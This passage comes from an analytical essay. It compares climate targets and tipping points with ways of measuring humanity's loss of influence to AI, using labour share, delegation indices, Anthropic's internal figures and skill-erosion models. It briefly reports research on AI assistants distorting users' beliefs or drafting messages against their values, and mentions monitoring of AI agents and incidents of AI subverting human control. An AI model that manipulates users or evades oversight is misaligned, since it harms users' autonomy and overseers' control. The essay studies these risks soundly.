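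They proposed replacing the single number with a set of "vital signs", including the concentration of carbon dioxide, the heat content of the oceans and temperatures at high latitudes. Victor and Kennel's reply to critics, *Getting Over the 2 Degree Limit on Global Warming* (2014), added that goals should reflect the diversity of what governments are trying to manage, and that the indicators should be rooted in what "real firms and governments can actually deliver". This is their best point, because a government can promise to close its coal plants by a certain year but can't promise a global temperature that no government controls.

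Two of their critics insisted that the number came from the science, but its history only partly supports this. Jaeger and Jaeger had already given a better answer to the complaint about feasibility. They compared the target to a speed limit, which isn't wrong just because drivers exceed it. If the world passes 2°C, people can still use the target to judge how far temperatures need to fall.

Knutti and his co-authors agreed that the target had failed to produce the necessary cuts in emissions, but they still considered temperature the best quantity to limit. They assessed several alternatives, including two on Victor and Kennel's list. Impacts do not closely follow the concentration of greenhouse gases, because temperatures would go on changing for decades even if concentrations stopped rising. Measurements of ocean heat cover a short period and are uncertain before the 2000s, and ocean heat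 has little to do with effects on land. If governments combined several targets, they would also have to agree on which to include and how to weight them.

Victor and Kennel's best objection to the 2°C target also applies to their own proposal, since governments cannot directly control ocean heat content any more than they can control temperature. Their argument makes a stronger case for adding lower-level performance indicators than for dropping the global target. Unlike a speed limit, which each driver can follow, the 2°C target does not specify what any country must do until governments have divided up the effort.

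### What a chosen number needs

The first requirement is one agreed quantity. Knutti and his co-authors say it must relate clearly to what people want to achieve, be measured accurately now and in the past, be easy to communicate, and be understood well enough to know how people affect it and can control it. Global temperature largely meets these criteria, though it misses some effects, such as ocean acidification, and averages out large differences between places. When the world has warmed by 2°C on average, some land areas may have warmed by as much as 5°C.

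A temperature limit also needs an agreed baseline. Nordhaus measured from the temperature of his own day and the EU from pre-industrial times, so the same number of degrees meant different things. "Pre-industrial" is also vague. When Knutti and his co-authors published their critique, IPCC assessments used it to mean 1750, not 1850–1900. The choice of baseline affects how much of the warming each country is responsible for.

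Governments also argued about the baseline at Yokohama. The draft diagram showed warming only since 1986–2005, which left out about 0.6°C that had already occurred. Countries including St Lucia, Bolivia and Saudi Arabia insisted on a second scale starting from 1850–1900. The baseline determines how much past change counts as part of the problem. If people set a limit on delegation to AI and counted only what was delegated after they agreed on it, they would accept all earlier delegation without having discussed it.

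A number also needs a group that demands it and keeps defending it. Several scientists and advisers proposed 2°C before a European minister took it up, and 1.5°C might have stayed marginal without AOSIS. In September 2026, after a UN Environment Programme report on passing 1.5°C, AOSIS's *Countries Cannot Walk Away From 1.5C* (2026) said the limit was "not an arbitrary goal" and that the report was no reason to surrender it. Victims of relative disempowerment would be harder to organise, because they may be growing richer as they lose influence, whereas islanders can point to land that the sea will take. The most likely equivalents of AOSIS are groups that lose bargaining power early and know it, such as trade unions in occupations that AI is taking over.

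The last requirement is a body with a mandate to review the limit. Without the review agreed at Cancún, countries that wanted 1.5°C would have had to renegotiate the whole agreement, and experts would have had no official forum in which to call 2°C inadequate. The review can also consider later findings. The glaciologist Chris Stokes, whose research supports a limit of about 1°C to protect the polar ice sheets, suggests in JURIST's *'Every fraction of a degree matters'* that governments might consider that limit in the review. A review can also loosen a limit, and governments that are failing to meet a target have a reason to prefer a weaker one, so the review's terms matter. At Cancún, governments agreed in advance to consider strengthening the goal, and they named 1.5°C as the stricter limit.

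## Can loss of human influence be measured as warming is?

Researchers have no agreed measure of human influence, but they have proposed several possible proxies, and in 2026 some of them published figures.

### Why temperature works as an index

Global average temperature has four properties that make it a good index of climate change. It is a physical quantity, so its measurement doesn't depend on anyone's views about climate policy. It has a baseline, the 1850–1900 average. Several groups measure it independently. Many kinds of harm grow as it rises, which is why the IPCC could plot five very different groups of risks against one temperature scale.

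Researchers still have to calculate the number, because no instrument measures the temperature of the whole planet. They collect readings from weather stations, ships and buoys, work out how far each is from the normal for that place and season, and average the differences over the Earth's surface. NASA, Britain's Met Office and other groups use different methods to fill gaps in the data, such as those in the Arctic. They share much of the raw data, so they aren't completely independent, but their recent estimates of total warming have differed by less than about 0.2°C. If one group made a serious mistake or gave in to political pressure, its figures would diverge from the others'.

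Human influence is harder to measure than warming because it is an ability, and an observer sees an ability only when people use it. People may be able to change what their government does but never try. Researchers therefore have to measure a proxy, such as income or the tasks people hand over to AI, and then argue that it changes along with influence.

### Measures for the economy, culture and politics

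Kulveit and colleagues suggest measures for each of the three systems they worry about. For the economy, they would track labour's share of output, AI's share counted separately from labour and capital, and how much AI systems spend without supervision. For culture, they would track how much widely consumed content people still create, and how common and deep relationships between people and AI systems become. Their political measures include the complexity of legislation, the role of AI in courts, policy-making and security forces, and how much democratic mechanisms still affect outcomes.

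Labour's share of national income comes closest to having the four properties. It isn't physical, but statisticians calculate it from national accounts under published rules. It has a long baseline, having stayed near 60% in the United States for over a century. Different bodies can calculate it, although they use much the same accounts and must decide how much of a self-employed person's income counts as pay for work. It falls short on the fourth property because it does not reliably track the harm.

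AI's share of output would be a more direct measure, but calculating it requires a rule for dividing credit. If an AI system drafts a contract and a lawyer corrects and signs it, somebody has to decide how much of the fee to attribute to the AI system. Mixed authorship also makes AI's share of content hard to measure, and the problem would get worse as AI writing became harder to recognise. The complexity of legislation is easier to measure, but laws were complicated long before AI, and an AI system could draft a short, clear law that no voter wanted.

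The effectiveness of democratic mechanisms is the measure closest to influence itself. Researchers can compare what voters want with what governments then do. Close agreement would be reassuring only if the voters had formed their views first, because it would also appear if AI-written media had persuaded them to want what the government was already planning.

Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge that many societal systems lack external reference points for judging how well they serve people. Delegation to AI has a natural baseline, because a few decades ago there was almost none. Human influence doesn't, because even in 1950, when people ran every institution, many people had no say in how those institutions were run.

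### If labour's share fell from 60% to 40%

If an economy produces 100 units of output a year, sells them for 1 each, and pays 60 in wages, labour's share is 60%. At least three changes could reduce that share to 40%.

| | Value of output | Wages | Public dividends | Labour's share | Does production depend on workers? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 100 | 60 | 0 | 60% | Yes |
| AI displacement | 200 | 80 | 0 | 40% | Much less |
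| Market power | 150 | 60 | 0 | 40% | Yes |
| AI with redistribution | 200 | 80 | 40 | 40% | Much less |

If AI displaces workers, output doubles but wages rise only from 60 to 80. This is relative disempowerment, in which workers are a third better off but businesses need them much less than before.

In the market-power case, which need not involve AI, a few large firms drive out their competitors and raise prices by half. They make the same goods with the same workers at the same wages. The workers' pay buys a third less, but a strike would stop production just as before.

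With redistribution, AI doubles output as in the displacement case, but the public owns part of the AI industry and receives 40 in dividends. Wages and dividends together give people 120, or 60% of output. Labour's share is still 40% because it counts only pay for work. If citizens control the fund that holds the shares and can use its votes to change what the companies do, they may have as much say over the economy as before.

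The same dividends could leave people with less influence. A government funded by AI wealth would, like a rentier state, depend less on its citizens' taxes, and Kulveit and colleagues add that it would gain economic leverage over citizens by distributing that wealth. To tell these situations apart, an analyst would need to know who can stop the payments.

Temperature readings don't show what caused the warming either. Climate scientists needed other evidence to rule out a brighter sun, such as the cooling of the upper atmosphere while the surface warmed. But a coral reef bleaches at the same temperature whatever caused the warming, so a temperature limit makes sense even before anyone has explained the rise. A fall in labour's share, by contrast, may or may not be a loss of human influence, depending on its cause.

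The index could also miss a real loss. If firms kept paying people to approve decisions that AI systems had effectively made, labour's share would barely move. Wages could be misleading too. In a simplified model that Kulveit and colleagues present, wages grow at first as AI takes over tasks, then collapse before automation is complete. A government that waited for wages to fall would have very little time to act.

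### Disempowerment in conversations

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for disempowerment in 1.5 million individual conversations that consumers had with Claude, an AI assistant, between 12 and 19 December 2025. Sharma and McCain work at Anthropic, which makes Claude, and their two co-authors also helped write *Gradual Disempowerment*.

They consider a person situationally disempowered to the extent that the person has inaccurate beliefs about reality, makes value judgements that are not true to their own values, or acts against those values. Their example is someone deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. An AI assistant might convince this person that the forest is only scrubland, pressure them into putting economic needs first, or draft a public comment that misstates their position.

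The researchers could seldom tell from a transcript what someone truly values, so they mostly rated the potential for disempowerment. One Claude model filtered out irrelevant conversations, and another rated the rest on a four-level scale from none to severe. In tests, more than 95% of its ratings were within one level of a human's, a loose standard with only four levels.

Severe potential to distort a user's beliefs appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about 1 in 1,300. The other two kinds were rarer. The researchers also looked for signs that the harm had happened. In 0.048% of conversations, a user seemed to have adopted a distorted belief, and in 0.018%, a user seemed to have acted against their own values, for example by sending a message Claude had drafted and then regretting it. These are probably underestimates, since people who regret following advice may never return to say so.

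Moderate or severe potential appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in less than 1% of those about software development.

Sharma and colleagues looked for a trend in more than 500,000 interactions that users had rated with a thumbs up or down between late 2024 and late 2025. Moderate or severe disempowerment potential became more common, with a sharp increase around June 2025. The increase followed the release of two new Claude models, but the researchers could not establish the cause. Different people may have started leaving ratings, or users may have become more willing to discuss their problems. When a weather station moves, climate researchers can check its readings against neighbouring stations. Other AI companies could provide a similar check by running the same analysis with the prompts that Sharma and colleagues have published.

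Users gave conversations with moderate or severe potential more positive ratings than average. Customer satisfaction could therefore improve while disempowerment got worse.

Situational disempowerment is also much narrower than a loss of human influence. Sharma and colleagues think even a prisoner can be empowered within his situation if he understands it and acts on his own values. By that definition, everyone could be fully empowered in a society where AI systems made all the important decisions.

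### Delegation that is possible

The Agent Delegability Index covers work across most of the world. In *The Delegation Divide*, Espinal Maya and Jiménez Londoño (2026) had two Claude models rate 18,796 task statements from a US database of occupations by how much of each task publicly available AI agents could do. An AI agent is a system that carries out several steps of work with tools such as a web browser. Partial delegation means an agent can do substantial parts of the task, but a person must still do an essential step or check the result. Full delegation means the person only assigns the task and accepts the finished work.

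The researchers weighted the ratings by employment in 146 countries and estimated that 35.2% of the world's task time was at least partly delegable in 2026, and 2.5% fully. The first share ranged from 22.5% in low-income countries to 48.7% in high-income ones, mainly because poorer countries have more people in farming, crafts and other physical work.

The researchers give a 95% interval of 33.9 to 36.7% for the main estimate, but it doesn't include uncertainty about the choice of model. The estimate depends heavily on that choice, since one model's ratings alone give 35.3% and the other's give 51.4%. The combined figure is close to the lower one because the researchers used the lower rating whenever the two models disagreed, which happened for about a third of the tasks. In a blind check of 300 tasks, human raters led by one of the researchers gave the same rating as the combined one for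 71% of the tasks, which is reasonable agreement.

Espinal Maya and Jiménez Londoño measure what work AI agents could do, whether or not anyone has delegated it to them. Their index could even fall as delegation increased, because it weights each occupation by how many people work in it. Suppose 35 out of 100 workers have jobs that AI agents could do. If employers replace 20 of them and those people find no other work, 15 of the remaining 80 workers have such jobs. The index would drop from 35% to about 19% while people were losing bargaining power.

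### Delegation inside one company

Anthropic has published figures on how much work it has already delegated to AI, but only for its own research. Raj reports in *AI is now building AI* that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development as of August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. "Leads" means that Claude can complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. It is the second-highest level on a scale that runs from no AI involvement to full autonomy. More than 90% of the work was at or above the next level down, where Claude does large parts of a task under close direction. None of the work was fully autonomous.

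According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, Anthropic compiled about 15,000 tasks from internal records and messages. Claude studied how each kind of task was done, and a separate Claude model rated how automated it was. The ratings therefore came from Anthropic's own models, and comparing the two would not reveal a bias they shared. Anthropic's interests are mixed, since it sells Claude but its chief executive has also called for a coordinated slowdown in AI development.

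The increase may also make Claude's improvement look faster than it was. If many tasks were just below the "leads" level in February, a modest improvement in Claude could have moved them all across it. The 26% figure shows that many tasks reached that level, but not how far each one moved.

Using human raters would not necessarily solve the problem. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reviewed a staff survey in an earlier Anthropic risk report and concluded that it provided little evidence about overall risk. Among other problems, the sample was small, and METR's previous research had found that people struggle to give calibrated answers to similar questions. Outside researchers also have little to check, because evidence on automated AI research comes almost entirely from patchy, voluntary releases by companies, according to *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a research centre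 at Georgetown University. Anthropic plans to bring in independent evaluators, which would help if they could choose the tasks and see the underlying records.

Some of Anthropic's other figures are closer to a measure of human control. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that about 30,000 AI agents were working on Anthropic's most-used internal platform at any one time. A monitoring system flagged roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and about 50 of the most urgent cases went to people. These figures indicate how rarely a person looks at a flagged case, but not whether that person could still change the outcome.

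### One index or several

A good index of delegation could show how quickly AI systems were taking over work, and in which fields. If several independent bodies rated the same tasks by the same rules every year, governments would have a record that no single company controlled. But the index could not show whether people were able to take the work back. An agency that delegated 26% of its tasks but kept its trained staff could probably resume the work more easily than one that delegated the same share and dismissed them. The index also could not show how much delegation is too much.

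Measured levels of delegation can also depend on which uses are counted. In one edition of its Economic Index, which tracks how people use Claude, Anthropic found that collaborative use had grown to just over half of conversations in its chat service, while automated use remained dominant among customers who connected Claude directly to their own software.

Gondauri and Batiashvili (2026), in *The Agentic Economy*, report separate indicators because a single index could hide differences between parts of the economy. They also note a worldwide lack of comparable data on delegated tasks and on people's ability to override AI systems. For AI research, *Measuring AI R&D Automation* proposes tracking several measures, including capital's share of spending, how researchers use their time, and incidents in which AI systems subvert human control.

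Several indicators would be better for diagnosis than one. In the labour-share example, profit margins in firms that use little AI would help distinguish market power from displacement, and the rules of the public fund would help show whether citizens were still in charge. But governments would have to agree on the list, and each would be tempted to emphasise the indicators that made it look good. Victor and Kennel's "vital signs" had the same drawback in climate policy.

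A short, fixed list of measures would limit that temptation. It could include the share of decisions in certain fields that AI systems make without a person, how often people override those systems and whether the overrides take effect, and whether policy still changes when voters' preferences do. It should also include the results of reversal tests, in which staff temporarily take back delegated work. Governments should publish these results separately, because an average could hide a collapse in one measure behind an improvement in another.

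Some indicators would be easier to produce than others. Epoch AI, the research organisation whose scale Anthropic used, warns against "streetlighting", which means extrapolating from whatever is easiest to measure. Counting delegated tasks is relatively easy because AI models can do the rating. Reversal tests are harder because somebody has to keep enough trained people to run them, but they provide the most direct evidence of whether a loss of influence is becoming permanent.

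## What are climate tipping points, and do they mark the targets?

Schellnhuber and his co-authors defended the Paris goal partly by citing tipping points. If a tipping point lay exactly at 1.5 or 2°C, the target would be a physical threshold as well as a limit that governments chose.

A tipping point is a level of pressure past which a system's own feedbacks carry it into a different state. A feedback is an effect that acts back on its cause. For example, as the surface of the Greenland ice sheet melts, it sinks into lower, warmer air and melts faster. Snowfall can make up for the loss while warming is modest. Past some level of warming, snowfall can't keep up, and the ice would keep shrinking even if the temperature stopped rising.

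An amplifying feedback does not always produce a tipping point. When Arctic sea ice melts in summer, it exposes dark water that absorbs more sunlight and melts more ice. But other processes, such as the ocean losing heat, dampen the effect, and the ice has shrunk roughly in line with total emissions. Armstrong McKay, Staal and colleagues (2022) therefore do not count summer sea ice as a tipping system in *Exceeding 1.5°C global warming could trigger multiple climate tipping points*. The loss of summer ice is serious, but it would probably stop if warming stopped.

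### A model with two stable states

One short equation is enough to show how tipping works:

dx/dt = r + x − x³

Here x is the state of the system, such as how much of an ice sheet is gone, and r is the pressure on it, such as warming. The left-hand side is how fast x changes. The units are arbitrary, so a value of r does not correspond to a particular number of degrees.

The system rests wherever the right-hand side is zero, which is at x = −1, 0 and 1 when r is 0. The two outer states are stable. If a shock moves x from −1 to −0.9, the right-hand side becomes −0.171, so x falls back towards −1. The middle state is unstable, like a ball balanced on a hilltop, and it separates the values of x that lead to the lower state from those that lead to the upper one.

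Suppose the system starts in the lower state and r rises slowly. The lower and middle states move towards each other. They are at about −0.79 and −0.34 when r = 0.3, and they meet at about −0.58 and disappear when r ≈ 0.385. Only the upper state remains, so x climbs to about 1.15. Mathematicians call this a fold bifurcation, and according to *To tip or not to tip* (Börner and Dijkstra, 2026), it shapes much of the thinking about tipping.

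Lowering r back to 0.385 does not restore the lower state. Even at r = 0, x stays in the upper state, at 1. It drops back only when r falls below −0.385, where the upper state disappears. A system has hysteresis when it does not return to its old state once the pressure returns to the level at which it changed. Between −0.385 and 0.385 either state is possible, and the system's history determines which one it is in.

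Greenland's ice behaves similarly. Armstrong McKay and colleagues report that an ice sheet could grow to cover the whole island only if global temperature were less than about 0.3 to 0.5°C above the pre-industrial level. The existing ice sheet can survive in a warmer climate because its high surface keeps it cold.

### Early warnings and their limits

The same equation suggests a possible way to detect an approaching tipping point. After a small shock, the system returns to the lower state at a rate of 3x² − 1, where x is the position of that state. At r = 0 the rate is 2, and half of the disturbance is gone after 0.35 units of time. At r = 0.38, just before the tipping point, the rate is 0.19 and the same recovery takes about 3.7 units, roughly ten times as long. The rate reaches zero at the tipping point. Scientists call this gradual loss of recovery speed critical slowing down.

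Researchers can look for slowing recovery without knowing the equation, because weather and other small shocks constantly disturb natural systems. When recovery is slow, each measurement resembles the previous one more closely, so autocorrelation rises. The effects of successive shocks also accumulate before they fade, so variance rises. If the shocks in the model are small, random and of constant size, the correlation between values one unit of time apart rises from 0.14 at r = 0 to 0.83 at r = 0.38, and variance increases about tenfold.

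Researchers have found signs of this kind in data from western Greenland, the Amazon and the Atlantic. The Amazon results suggest that about three-quarters of the forest now recovers more slowly than it used to. The Atlantic evidence is weaker because it comes from indirect traces of the currents, and the IPCC has low confidence in estimates of how the currents have changed. Researchers can't tell from any of these signs when a system would tip.

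The method assumes that pressure rises slowly compared with how fast the system adjusts. Greenhouse gases are increasing much too fast for an ice sheet to keep up. The ice may still look stable after it has passed the threshold, so measurements of its recent behaviour may not reveal the danger in time.

In some systems, a fast change causes tipping that a slow one would not. Börner and Dijkstra show this with a model whose fold is at a pressure of 1. They raised the pressure to only 0.7. When the increase took 200 units of time, the system stayed in its original state, but when it took about 143, the system tipped. Someone watching only the pressure level would have thought both runs were safe.

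A large random shock can also tip a system while the pressure is constant. In the equation above, a push of about 0.45 is enough at r = 0.3, compared with 1 at r = 0. This kind of tipping can happen without any gradual slowing beforehand, so there may be no warning.

The method can also fail in systems that do not behave like the equation. Some respond steeply to pressure but have no second stable state, and some change abruptly only because the pressure did. More variable weather can raise the variance too, causing a false alarm. The signs are therefore most convincing when researchers already have physical reasons to expect a fold.

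### From nine tipping elements to sixteen

A tipping element is a large part of the Earth system that can have a tipping point. Lenton, Held, Schellnhuber and colleagues introduced the term in *Tipping elements in the Earth's climate system* (2008). They reviewed the literature, drew on a workshop and asked experts to help rank the candidates. Their shortlist had nine elements, including the Greenland and West Antarctic ice sheets, the Amazon rainforest, the Indian monsoon and Arctic summer sea ice.

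The review was partly a response to "increasing political demand to define and justify binding temperature targets". By then EU ministers had been committed to 2°C for twelve years, so the list could support that number but could not have been its origin. Some early estimates were also above 2°C, including the 2008 range of 3.5 to 5.5°C above pre-industrial levels for both the West Antarctic ice sheet and the main Atlantic circulation.

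Armstrong McKay and colleagues reassessed the list in 2022, using evidence from past climates, observations and computer models. They identified nine elements that matter to the whole Earth system and seven with mainly regional effects. For each one, they used their own judgement to set a lowest, best and highest estimate of the warming at which it would tip. These are their results for four of the sixteen:

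| Element | Lowest | Best | Highest | Time to change state | Confidence in threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greenland ice sheet | 0.8°C | 1.5°C | 3°C | 10,000 years | High |
| Tropical coral reefs | 1°C | 1.5°C | 2°C | 10 years | High |
| Amazon rainforest | 2°C | 3.5°C | 6°C | 100 years | Low |
| Atlantic circulation | 1.4°C | 4°C | 8°C | 50 years | Low |

The times are best estimates as well. Greenland could lose its ice in about 1,000 years if warming went far past the threshold.

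Much of the width of these ranges comes from disagreement between models. For Greenland, the threshold was about 1.6°C in one model and 2.7°C in another. A third had no threshold for total collapse, although some of its ice loss was irreversible. The Atlantic circulation carries warm, salty water north, where it cools, becomes denser and sinks. The salt it brings helps keep it going, but rain and meltwater dilute that salt. The circulation collapsed at 1.4 to 1.9°C in three runs of one model and at 2.2 to 2.5°C in two runs of another. In other models it only weakened gradually, but the IPCC considers such models unrealistically stable.

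Tipping can also depend on pressures other than temperature. The Amazon forest recycles about a third of the rain that falls on its basin, so clearing trees makes the rest of the forest drier. The range in the table does not account for deforestation, which would probably lower the threshold. Governments could therefore push the forest closer to tipping by allowing more clearing, even if they kept warming constant.

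### Where 1.5 and 2°C fall in the ranges

Four of the sixteen best estimates are exactly 1.5°C: those for the Greenland ice sheet, the West Antarctic ice sheet, tropical coral reefs, and the abrupt thaw of permafrost, which is ground that normally stays frozen all year. Each figure is a rounded value within a wide range, so the four estimates support the lower Paris target less strongly than they appear to. The threshold for Greenland might be well below 1.5°C or as high as 3°C.

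If Greenland's threshold were equally likely to lie anywhere between 0.8 and 3°C of warming, the chance of having passed it would be about 32% at 1.5°C and 55% at 2°C. Every extra tenth of a degree would add about 4.5 percentage points, with no jump at either target. If values near the best estimate were more likely, the risk would rise faster there, but still gradually.

The risk of tipping increases between 1.5 and 2°C, but it doesn't jump suddenly at either target. Armstrong McKay and colleagues call tipping "possible" once warming exceeds the lowest estimate of an element's threshold and "likely" once it exceeds the best estimate. Within the Paris range of 1.5 to just under 2°C, they find tipping likely for six elements and possible for four more. Going from 1.5 to 2°C makes the loss of both ice sheets more likely and takes warming to the highest threshold estimate for coral reefs. It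 also passes 1.8°C, the best estimate for a collapse of the deep mixing of water south of Greenland. That collapse could cool the North Atlantic region by about 3°C within a decade or so.

Even the lowest estimates do not provide a safe margin. When the 2022 assessment appeared, the world had already warmed by about 1.1°C, which was within the estimated threshold ranges for five tipping points. Armstrong McKay and colleagues concluded that, "setting aside achievability", limiting warming to about 1°C would minimise the chance of tipping. Passing a threshold does not necessarily make the change inevitable at once, since a slow system such as an ice sheet might survive a brief overshoot.

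More research has not always narrowed the estimated ranges for tipping thresholds. *The risk of a hothouse Earth trajectory* (Ripple, Wolf and colleagues, 2026) gives a range of 0.8 to 3.4°C for Greenland, slightly wider than in 2022. The estimate for West Antarctica had earlier fallen from 3.5–5.5°C to 1–3°C.

### The 2025 report on corals and governance

The second Global Tipping Points Report, which about 160 scientists published in October 2025, suggested that warm-water coral reefs may already have passed their tipping point. Corals depend on algae that live in their tissue. When the water is too warm, they expel the algae, turn white and often starve. Each reef bleaches separately, but reefs across a thousand kilometres can bleach at nearly the same time, so scientists treat them as one tipping element.

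Ripple and colleagues give an updated best estimate of 1.2°C for the coral tipping point and say that warming has probably exceeded it. The geoscientist Alexandra Phillips, writing for *The Conversation*, reports that the highest estimate is now 1.5°C, and that above it corals have a 99% chance of tipping, with only isolated patches of reef surviving. Of the tipping points, this one comes closest to matching a Paris target, but widespread reef loss becomes almost certain at 1.5°C, so a limit meant to protect reefs would have to be lower.

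*Governance of Earth system tipping points* (Milkoreit and Willcock, 2025), in the report's section on policy, tabulates seven ways in which tipping differs from ordinary climate change. Once a system has tipped, later cuts in emissions may not restore it. Change may also speed up, have larger effects, or go in the opposite direction from the one people have prepared for. For example, northern Europe could become much colder if the Atlantic circulation collapsed, so a government that had planned only for heat would have spent money on the wrong defences.

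The harm may also fall on different places, including rich countries where people now feel relatively safe, and some of it may take forms nobody has foreseen. One tipping element can also trigger another. Meltwater from Greenland can weaken the Atlantic circulation, which would shift tropical rainfall and could dry parts of the Amazon.

The table lists what governments should do about each difference. They should act before a threshold is passed, revise their adaptation plans, and coordinate across sectors so that one failure does not spread to others. Milkoreit and Willcock also argue that speeding up existing climate policy is not enough. But the most important preventive measure in their table is a rapid phase-out of greenhouse gas emissions, which governments already have reason to pursue. Local measures, such as stopping pollution near reefs or deforestation, would also help. The table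 therefore gives more reason to change how governments prepare for damage than how they try to prevent it.

### The dispute over the term

Some climate researchers would rather stop using "tipping points" as a general label. Kopp, Gilmore and colleagues (2025), in *‘Tipping points’ confuse and can distract from urgent climate action*, argue that it groups together processes with little in common. In popular use, a tipping point is both sudden and self-sustaining, but ice sheet loss, though self-sustaining, takes centuries or longer. Writers have also extended the term to electric cars and food waste.

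Their second complaint is that the word "point" suggests a definite threshold even where there may not be one. In at least one climate model, the Atlantic circulation collapses in some runs but not in others under exactly the same emissions. More research could narrow the range of warming in which collapse is possible, but in such a model no single temperature separates the runs that collapse from those that don't.

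Kopp and colleagues also object to using tipping points to set or defend targets. If scientists knew that several systems would tip at exactly 1.50°C, governments might have reason to hold warming at 1.49°C by almost any means, including spraying reflective particles into the upper atmosphere. The actual thresholds are too uncertain to justify that. Yet Kopp and colleagues found phrases such as "the 1.5°C tipping point" in news reports and scientific papers, and they cite 2017 research showing that participants in climate negotiations commonly confused tipping points with targets. If warming passes 1.5°C and no obvious disaster follows, people may conclude that scientists raised a false alarm.

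The evidence that the term confuses people is stronger than the evidence that it discourages action. Kopp and colleagues cite an experiment in which some people read about gradual climate change and others read about tipping points. The two groups did not differ significantly in whether they thought people could control climate change. This gives little support to the claim that the term motivates people, but it doesn't show that the term demoralises them either. Kopp and colleagues present the link between the term and fear and fatalism as a hypothesis to test.

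The Breakthrough Institute, an American environmental think tank, makes a similar case in its essay *There Is No Climate Tipping Point* (2023). The essay argues that "tipping" wrongly suggests speed and "point" wrongly suggests a single, known threshold, when harm increases gradually. It also warns that a supposed deadline a few years away makes slower work, such as building nuclear power stations or developing low-carbon aircraft, look useless.

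The essay's title overstates its argument. The essay denies that the whole planet is approaching a point of runaway warming, but accepts that a single system, such as Antarctica's Thwaites Glacier, may have a tipping point. Its assurance that people will always be the main influence on the climate is reasonable for global temperature. It would be less reassuring to people if a collapsing ice sheet was going to flood their coast, because they could do little to stop the ice.

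Timothy Lenton, who led the 2008 paper, answered Kopp and colleagues in an email to the magazine Grist. He said they had misrepresented his and his colleagues' efforts to clarify the term, and that readers might wrongly conclude that tipping points do not exist. In his experience, the idea helps people understand the risks of climate change.

Some researchers who use the term argue that when a change would be severe and irreversible, not knowing where the threshold lies strengthens the case for precaution (Milkoreit and Willcock; Ripple and colleagues). This is sound advice for a single cautious decision-maker. It may work less well for governments that must act together, since laboratory experiments have found that groups cooperate less when they don't know where a threshold is.

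Despite their disagreement, both sides accept that thresholds are uncertain and that every fraction of a degree matters. Kopp and colleagues want scientists to state separately whether a change is abrupt, irreversible or self-amplifying, and to speak of "potential surprises" in public. That would prevent some confusion, but "surprise" poorly describes a process that scientists have studied for decades and may be able to see coming.

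Börner and Dijkstra would keep the word "tipping" but define it more strictly. They compare its popularity with that of catastrophe theory, a mathematical account of sudden change that became fashionable in the 1970s and lost credibility after people applied it too loosely. They propose that researchers use "tipping" for an event and require two kinds of evidence. Researchers must show that the system stopped responding in proportion to the pressure on it and settled into a different pattern, and they must identify the feedback that drove the change.

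## Could dependence on AI have a tipping point?

By Börner and Dijkstra's standard, anyone who claims that dependence on AI could reach a tipping point has to identify the feedback that would drive it. In the basic loop, relying on AI would make people less able to manage without it, which would lead them to rely on it more. Researchers have described such loops in people's skills, in the links between social systems, and in society's ability to respond to threats. As with Arctic sea ice, an amplifying feedback would not prove a tipping point on its own, because other processes might keep it in check.

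### Skill loss in two equations

Park, Kim and Han (2026), in *The enrichment paradox*, model how a population's skill changes as it delegates work to AI. This is a mathematical model, not an observation, and nobody has seen a population tip in the way it predicts. It has two equations:

dH/dt = α(H + ε)(1 − H)(1 − D) − βHD

dD/dt = γ(K − H)D(1 − D) + δD²(1 − D)

H is human capability, on a scale from 0 to 1, and D is the share of tasks that people delegate. In the first equation, people learn only from tasks they still do themselves, and they learn very slowly when they have almost no skill to build on. The small constant ε lets them start learning again even when they have no skill left. They forget in proportion to how much they delegate.

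In the second equation, K is AI's capability on the same scale. People delegate more when AI is better than they are and when others are delegating too. If K is 0.9 and human capability is 0.8, AI leads by 0.1. If delegation then erodes human capability to 0.6, the lead grows to 0.3. People now have three times as much reason to delegate, and they get less of the practice that would restore their skill.

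While K is below 1, the population can settle into either full skill with no delegation or no skill with complete delegation, depending on where it starts. When K reaches 1, the skilled state stops being stable.

Park and colleagues simulated 100 people with some random variation and put the critical threshold lower, at about 0.85, the value of K at which capability fell most steeply. Average capability stayed above 0.8 when K was below 0.8, but ended at 0.59 when K was 0.85 and at 0.16 when K was 0.9. The threshold depends partly on the starting point. The simulated people began with a capability of about 0.8, but when Park and colleagues started the equations at 0.95 with hardly any delegation, capability stayed near 1 for every K below 1.

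Park and colleagues placed real AI systems on the scale by dividing each system's scores on four professional benchmarks by those of human experts. The ratio was 0.86 for GPT-4 in March 2023 and 0.94 to 0.96 for later models, which would mean AI passed the threshold years ago. They treat these values as upper bounds because benchmarks may overstate how well AI does real work.

### How well the data support the model

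The forgetting rate β comes from four earlier studies, with one data point each:

| Skill | Loss used in the model | Period | Forgetting rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics with GPT-4 | 17% | 4 sessions | 0.047 per session |
| Colonoscopy with AI | 21% | 12 weeks | 0.02 per week |
| Finding one's way with satellite navigation | 30% | 36 months | 0.01 per month |
| Flying with autopilot | 38% | 240 months | 0.002 per month |

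A single data point can't test the model, because the forgetting rate can be chosen to fit any loss. Two of the loss figures are also rough conversions. The 38% is the share of pilots who failed certain tasks, and the 30% is inferred from a correlation between using satellite navigation and declining spatial memory.

Park and colleagues also fitted the model to mathematics scores from PISA, an international test of 15-year-olds, in 15 countries between 2003 and 2022. With three parameters, it accounted for about 95% of the variation. But they used only the first equation and took the level of delegation from data on internet use. The fit therefore didn't test whether losing skill makes people delegate more, the part of the loop that produces the tipping point. They acknowledge that the evidence supports their rates of decline but not the threshold, which they call a hypothesis.

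They also conclude that the loss would be practically irreversible. They calculate that regaining half of full capability from zero would take about 2,000 time steps, even if all AI were removed. This figure appears to be a mistake. With the same rates, their first equation gives about 92 steps, because learning speeds up as skill returns. Falling from full capability to a tenth of it under complete delegation takes about 77 steps. In this model, people stay dependent mainly because they keep using AI, and without it they would recover almost as fast as they declined.

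In the simulations, when K was 0.9, making people do 20% of their tasks without AI nearly doubled their final capability, but only to about 0.31. To keep capability above half, they had to do 40% of their tasks without AI.

### When people copy their colleagues

*Skill erosion, individual memory and the reversibility of AI adoption* (Lambiotte, 2026) simulates people who each have their own skill level and can copy colleagues who are doing better. The value of unaided work equals the worker's skill, up to 1 for an expert. AI-assisted work has the same value whoever does it.

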